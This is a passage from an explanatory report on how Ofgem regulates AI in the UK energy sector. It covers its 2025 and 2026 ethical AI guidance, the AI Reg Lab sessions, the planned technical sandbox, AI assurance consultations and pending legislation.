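- **A wider remit:** ministers could appoint Ofgem to regulate more activities, including managing consumers' energy contracts and operating the products that use energy in their homes. Ofgem could then oversee companies whose AI switches customers' tariffs or controls their heating, even if they do not supply energy.

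The government also proposed letting Ofgem change licence conditions more quickly in urgent cases and enforce consumer law without going to court. All of these changes require legislation.

The Energy Independence Bill would make some of these changes. Norton Rose Fulbright's *King's Speech implications for UK regulated companies and their investors* traces measures in the planned bill, including regulation of energy brokers, to the review. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero confirmed that the bill would bring brokers and price comparison services under regulation. The bill would also let Ofgem act on "unfair" bonuses, according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026). Its long title, which lists its main subjects, does not mention AI. The bill was still before the Commons in early December 2026, so Ofgem's powers had not yet changed.

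Ofgem can improve detection before the bill passes. The UK government told it to make better use of its existing powers to collect and analyse data, and to identify risks earlier. But people who dealt with Ofgem had told the review that its technical and digital skills, including in AI and cyber security, had not kept pace with the market. The government asked Ofgem to assess the skills it would need and produce a plan in the second half of 2026. It also expected Ofgem to make progress on wider reform before using any new powers.

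## What did Ofgem say it would do next, and what has it done?

Ofgem ended the strategy with next steps under three headings: horizon scanning, sandboxing and advice, and monitoring and enforcement. By December 2026 it had published and revised its guidance and was running regular sessions where companies could discuss their AI plans. There was little evidence that it had acted on some of its smaller promises.

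| Heading in the strategy | Promise | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Monitor developments in AI | Consumer research in 2024, workshops with the industry in 2026 |
| Horizon scanning | Set up a best practice forum | No sign of a permanent forum |
| Sandboxing and advice | Review the regulations | Consulted on whether they were adequate, then kept them |
| Sandboxing and advice | Engage with companies early | AI Reg Lab running since 2025; technical sandbox approved in June 2026 |
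| Sandboxing and advice | Publish guidance | Issued in May 2025, revised in May 2026 |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Train staff | No sign of published results |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Build a repository of good examples | No sign of a repository, but some examples in the guidance |

Ofgem listed no enforcement measures under the heading "monitoring and enforcement". Trained staff and a collection of good examples might help it recognise bad practice, but they would not alert it to hidden breaches. Ofgem also gave no dates for the steps, so outsiders could not easily judge whether it was on schedule.

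### What ministers had asked for

Ministers had invited regulators to be more specific. In the annex to the Ofcom letter, Donelan suggested that the regulator state how many people worked on AI, how much money it had allocated to AI and what skills it lacked. Donelan also suggested a plan for the next 12 months, including steps to fill any skills gaps.

Ofgem probably received much the same list. Its strategic approach covered the more general topics, such as the relevant law and the risks of AI, but gave no staff numbers or budget. Ofgem was free to leave these out, but without them readers could not tell whether it had the people and money to do what it promised. Whether it did became a more pressing question in 2026, when the government's review of Ofgem reported concerns about its technical skills.

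In January 2026 the government asked 19 regulators, including Ofgem, to publish a new AI plan by May 2026 and to report every year. Ofgem's May 2026 guidance lists its past and planned work on AI, and the list does not include such a plan. However, the list concerns guidance and regulatory tools, so Ofgem may have published one elsewhere.

### The guidance for companies

Ofgem's most important promise was to issue guidance, because its case for not changing the law relied on that guidance. It published a draft in December 2024 and asked whether the existing rules were adequate for AI and whether the good practice in the draft was sufficient. Respondents included large suppliers, network companies, Citizens Advice and the Health and Safety Executive.

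Ofgem published the final version of its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, on 20 May 2025, almost 13 months after the strategy. In the foreword, Ofgem called good practice guidance proportionate for the time being, but said it had "not ruled out going further in future".

The guidance asks companies to achieve four outcomes:

- **Safety:** companies should consider where they are using AI and how people might misuse it. A failure could have a negligible effect in one system and cause a power cut in another.
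- **Security:** companies should plan for attacks from the outset, including attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the data that a model learns from.
- **Fairness:** companies should look for unintentional bias that could lead to discrimination.
- **Environmental sustainability:** companies should manage the environmental impact of AI throughout its life, including the electricity that data centres use.

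Unlike the white paper's five principles, these four outcomes include sustainability. The principles of accountability, transparency and redress appear in the guidance as ways of achieving the outcomes rather than as outcomes themselves. This suits Ofgem's preference for regulating results, although a customer might value an explanation even when the result was fair.

The practical advice covers governance, risk and staff competence. Companies should give named people responsibility for AI and consider appointing an AI officer. They should also decide which personal data to remove before training a model, because Ofgem warns that there is no practical and robust way to remove it afterwards.

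Ofgem advises companies to treat AI as one part of a larger system. The AI's own reliability may be impossible to determine, so much of the protection has to come from the people and equipment around it. For example, a company that uses AI to control a large battery could add a conventional safety system that keeps the battery within safe limits whatever the AI does. Human oversight can also help, but Ofgem warns that overseers may trust the AI too much or too little.

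None of this is binding by itself, though suppliers must still meet their licence conditions. In the 2024 draft, Ofgem said the guidance "aims to avoid placing additional requirements on licensees". Energy UK (2025) understood Ofgem's general approach to be reactive, with no action where the risk to customers was low, and its members supported this.

Ofgem's wording sometimes blurs this distinction. The 2026 edition is for everyone involved with AI in the sector, including technology companies and AI developers, and says they "must ensure AI systems serve energy consumers fairly". A supplier already has that duty under its licence, but a software developer without a licence does not.

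### Why Ofgem added more on transparency

Ofgem held workshops on transparency and explainability in January and February 2026, then revised the text and published the second edition on 13 May 2026. It explained that companies were increasingly using AI in areas that directly affect people, such as customer service, pricing and automated decisions. They were also using more advanced systems, including AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

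The revision also addresses explainability, for which Ofgem had found no matching energy rule in 2024. Ofgem uses "transparency" to include telling people when they are dealing with AI and giving them useful information about it. Explainability goes further and means helping people understand a particular result well enough to challenge it. Neither necessarily requires a company to publish its code or data.

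In one of Ofgem's examples, a supplier could use AI to infer a household's routines or social and economic circumstances from its energy use. It might then use those inferences to set prices or decide who can have a tariff, without the household knowing. Ofgem suggests telling customers the main factors behind any AI decision that has a material effect on them.

Under a new good practice, companies should keep records of the basis for AI decisions and give users a way to escalate decisions that seem wrong, biased or opaque. For instance, if a supplier's software refused a customer a payment plan, staff could consult the record when the customer complained.

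The company still decides how much explanation is proportionate. Ofgem also accepts "black boxes", systems whose workings people cannot fully understand. A company using one should test it and may need to check its output against reliable data or expert opinion. It must then decide whether it can tolerate the remaining uncertainty. This approach is reasonable for a forecast that the company can later compare with the weather, but harder to accept for a decision about a customer's debt, because there may be no obvious correct answer to check it against.

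### The AI Reg Lab

The AI Reg Lab (short for "regulatory laboratory") is Ofgem's main way to engage with companies early. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab call for submissions* describes it as a "table-top exercise", so participants discuss an AI system rather than run it.

An energy company submits a real or hypothetical use of AI, with a technology partner if it has one. If Ofgem selects the proposal, the company discusses it with Ofgem staff and an independent panel of AI and regulatory experts. They check the proposal against the guidance and energy rules and consider what could go wrong. Ofgem then publishes an anonymous summary. Taking part does not give the company approval for its system, and the company is still responsible for obeying the law.

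Ofgem piloted its AI Reg Lab in February 2025 and made it permanent that October, with sessions planned every four months. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* describes two hypothetical systems discussed at the October session. One was a chatbot that would judge customers' feelings from what they wrote and transfer them to a person if they seemed vulnerable. Participants were concerned that such systems could misclassify people, and they wanted customers who struggle with digital services to have equal access to support. The other system would help plan infrastructure. Participants wanted it to have human oversight, records of what the AI did and a "kill switch".

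The February 2026 session covered a pilot project in which a company wanted to use generative AI to organise old equipment records and fill in missing information, partly with synthetic (computer-generated) data. The long-term aim was to predict when equipment would need maintenance.

An entry invented by the AI may look like a real one. If the records omit a valve's age and the AI supplies a plausible figure, an engineer who mistakes it for a genuine record might inspect the valve too late. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), participants wanted clear labels separating authoritative data from AI inferences, along with confidence levels and a full record of changes. They also worried about losing the knowledge of experienced staff, who may be the only people able to spot a mistake.

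The July session considered AI that helps companies decide where to invest in critical infrastructure. Participants agreed that people should make the decisions and remain accountable for them. They also thought companies should not rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it. That is stricter than Ofgem's guidance on black boxes. However, the findings, also titled *AI Reg Lab* (2026), are the participants' views and not Ofgem's policy.

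The lab seems useful for the companies that take part, but others learn less from it. The summaries do not explain how any licence condition would apply to the systems discussed, which is probably what another company would most want to know. Only one of the four systems, the chatbot, dealt directly with customers, so the lab has produced little public advice on pricing, billing or debt collection.

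### The technical sandbox

Companies will be able to test working AI systems in a technical sandbox, a controlled environment separate from live energy services. Ofgem first asked for views in its *AI Technical Sandbox* (2025), open from 24 July to 18 September 2025. *AI Technical Sandbox* (2026), a consultation that ran from 26 January to 20 March, proposed a 12-month pilot. Ofgem received 32 responses and decided on 3 June to go ahead.

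Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) explains how the pilot should work. Companies will propose a specific use of AI and say how they would measure success. Ofgem will choose a small number of valuable proposals that can be tested safely. The companies will then test their systems, usually with representative, anonymised or synthetic data, and document how the systems behave. For example, a network company might test how its fault forecasts cope with a simulated storm without putting anyone's supply at risk.

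As with the Reg Lab, taking part in the technical sandbox will not mean that Ofgem has approved a system. It also will not exempt companies from any rules. Ofgem has a separate Energy Regulation Sandbox for live trials that need exemptions, and has proposed a Future Regulation Sandbox for testing rule changes before adopting them.

Respondents supported the idea but disagreed about who should be allowed to lead a project. Some wanted technology companies and start-ups to be able to apply on their own. Ofgem decided that the lead applicant must be a licensee, a market participant or an operator of essential services, with technology companies as partners. This gives Ofgem a company it can hold accountable, but a start-up must first persuade an energy company to lead its application.

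Energy UK (2026) argued that 12 months was "too long for an initial pilot" because AI was changing quickly. It suggested four 12-week pilots within a year, each on a different theme. Ofgem kept the 12-month period but said it would contain one or more shorter rounds of testing, which partly meets Energy UK's proposal without committing Ofgem to four rounds.

Ofgem planned to publish instructions for participants in autumn 2026 and open applications in late autumn. By early December, there was no sign that the pilot had begun. A short delay would not be surprising, because Ofgem had said it would launch only once its guidance, governance and staff were ready. Testing was not due to start until early 2027, and Ofgem expects to publish the lessons by the end of that year. On that timetable, companies' first technical tests will come almost three years after the strategy.

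The tests should be good at revealing technical faults, including failures in rare conditions. They will probably be less useful for finding harms that build up gradually among customers, because the sandbox does not involve real customers.

### The forum, the repository and staff training

Ofgem's lists of its AI work do not include the best practice forum. Its *Artificial intelligence* page mentions meetings with stakeholders in August 2025, and the workshops on transparency followed in early 2026. These let companies exchange ideas but were not a permanent forum. For the sandbox pilot, Ofgem says only that its engagement may include working groups and open forums. The 2026 guidance suggests that companies themselves use forums to share lessons about AI.

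The repository has not appeared in those lists either. The closest substitute is the guidance's chapter on uses such as forecasting, trading and customer service. It describes the risks of each use and what companies should consider, but does not collect real projects and their results. The Reg Lab summaries include a real project, but not in enough detail for another company to copy it. A repository would help smaller companies, which may not be able to afford their own trials.

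Staff training is harder to trace because a regulator can do it without announcing it. Ofgem's involvement in the Reg Lab must have given some staff practical experience. Ofgem has not said in its published lists how many people it has trained or what they can now do.

### Asking companies for evidence

In June 2026 Ofgem acknowledged a problem that its guidance had not resolved, which is that governance and risk management frameworks "may not always provide sufficient confidence about how AI systems perform in practice". A company can have an AI policy, a responsible manager and a well-informed board and still use a model that gives poor results.

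Its proposed remedy is AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system meets criteria such as legal requirements or standards. For a debt collection model, this could mean testing whether it treats disabled customers worse than others, then repeating the test after launch. Other methods include trying to make a system fail, monitoring it in use and asking an independent auditor to examine it.

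Ofgem ran a call for input on assurance from 17 June to 12 August. It asked companies how they show that their AI is safe, fair and effective, which risks are hardest to assess and where they lack tools or skills. It also asked how rigorous the checks should be for critical infrastructure, what risks AI pricing creates and whether assurance should include independent audits or certificates.

Early discussions had suggested that the sector had no shared understanding of how much evidence was enough. Companies also had limited means of monitoring AI as it operated. Without a common standard, one supplier might test its chatbot on a few typical questions while another tested its own on thousands, and both could claim to have checked their chatbots.

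Assurance could partly make up for Ofgem's difficulty in detecting breaches, but only if the evidence reaches someone who can act on it. Ofgem asked what information would be most useful to consumers, boards, senior managers and affected groups, but did not specifically ask what companies should report to Ofgem itself. If a company found that its software was treating customers unfairly, Ofgem might still not hear about it.

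Ofgem had planned to review the responses in autumn 2026 and, if the case for guidance was strong, consult formally in early 2027. It appears to have moved faster. By mid-November it had opened a consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, on a proposal to introduce guidance. The proposed guidance would again set out good practice.
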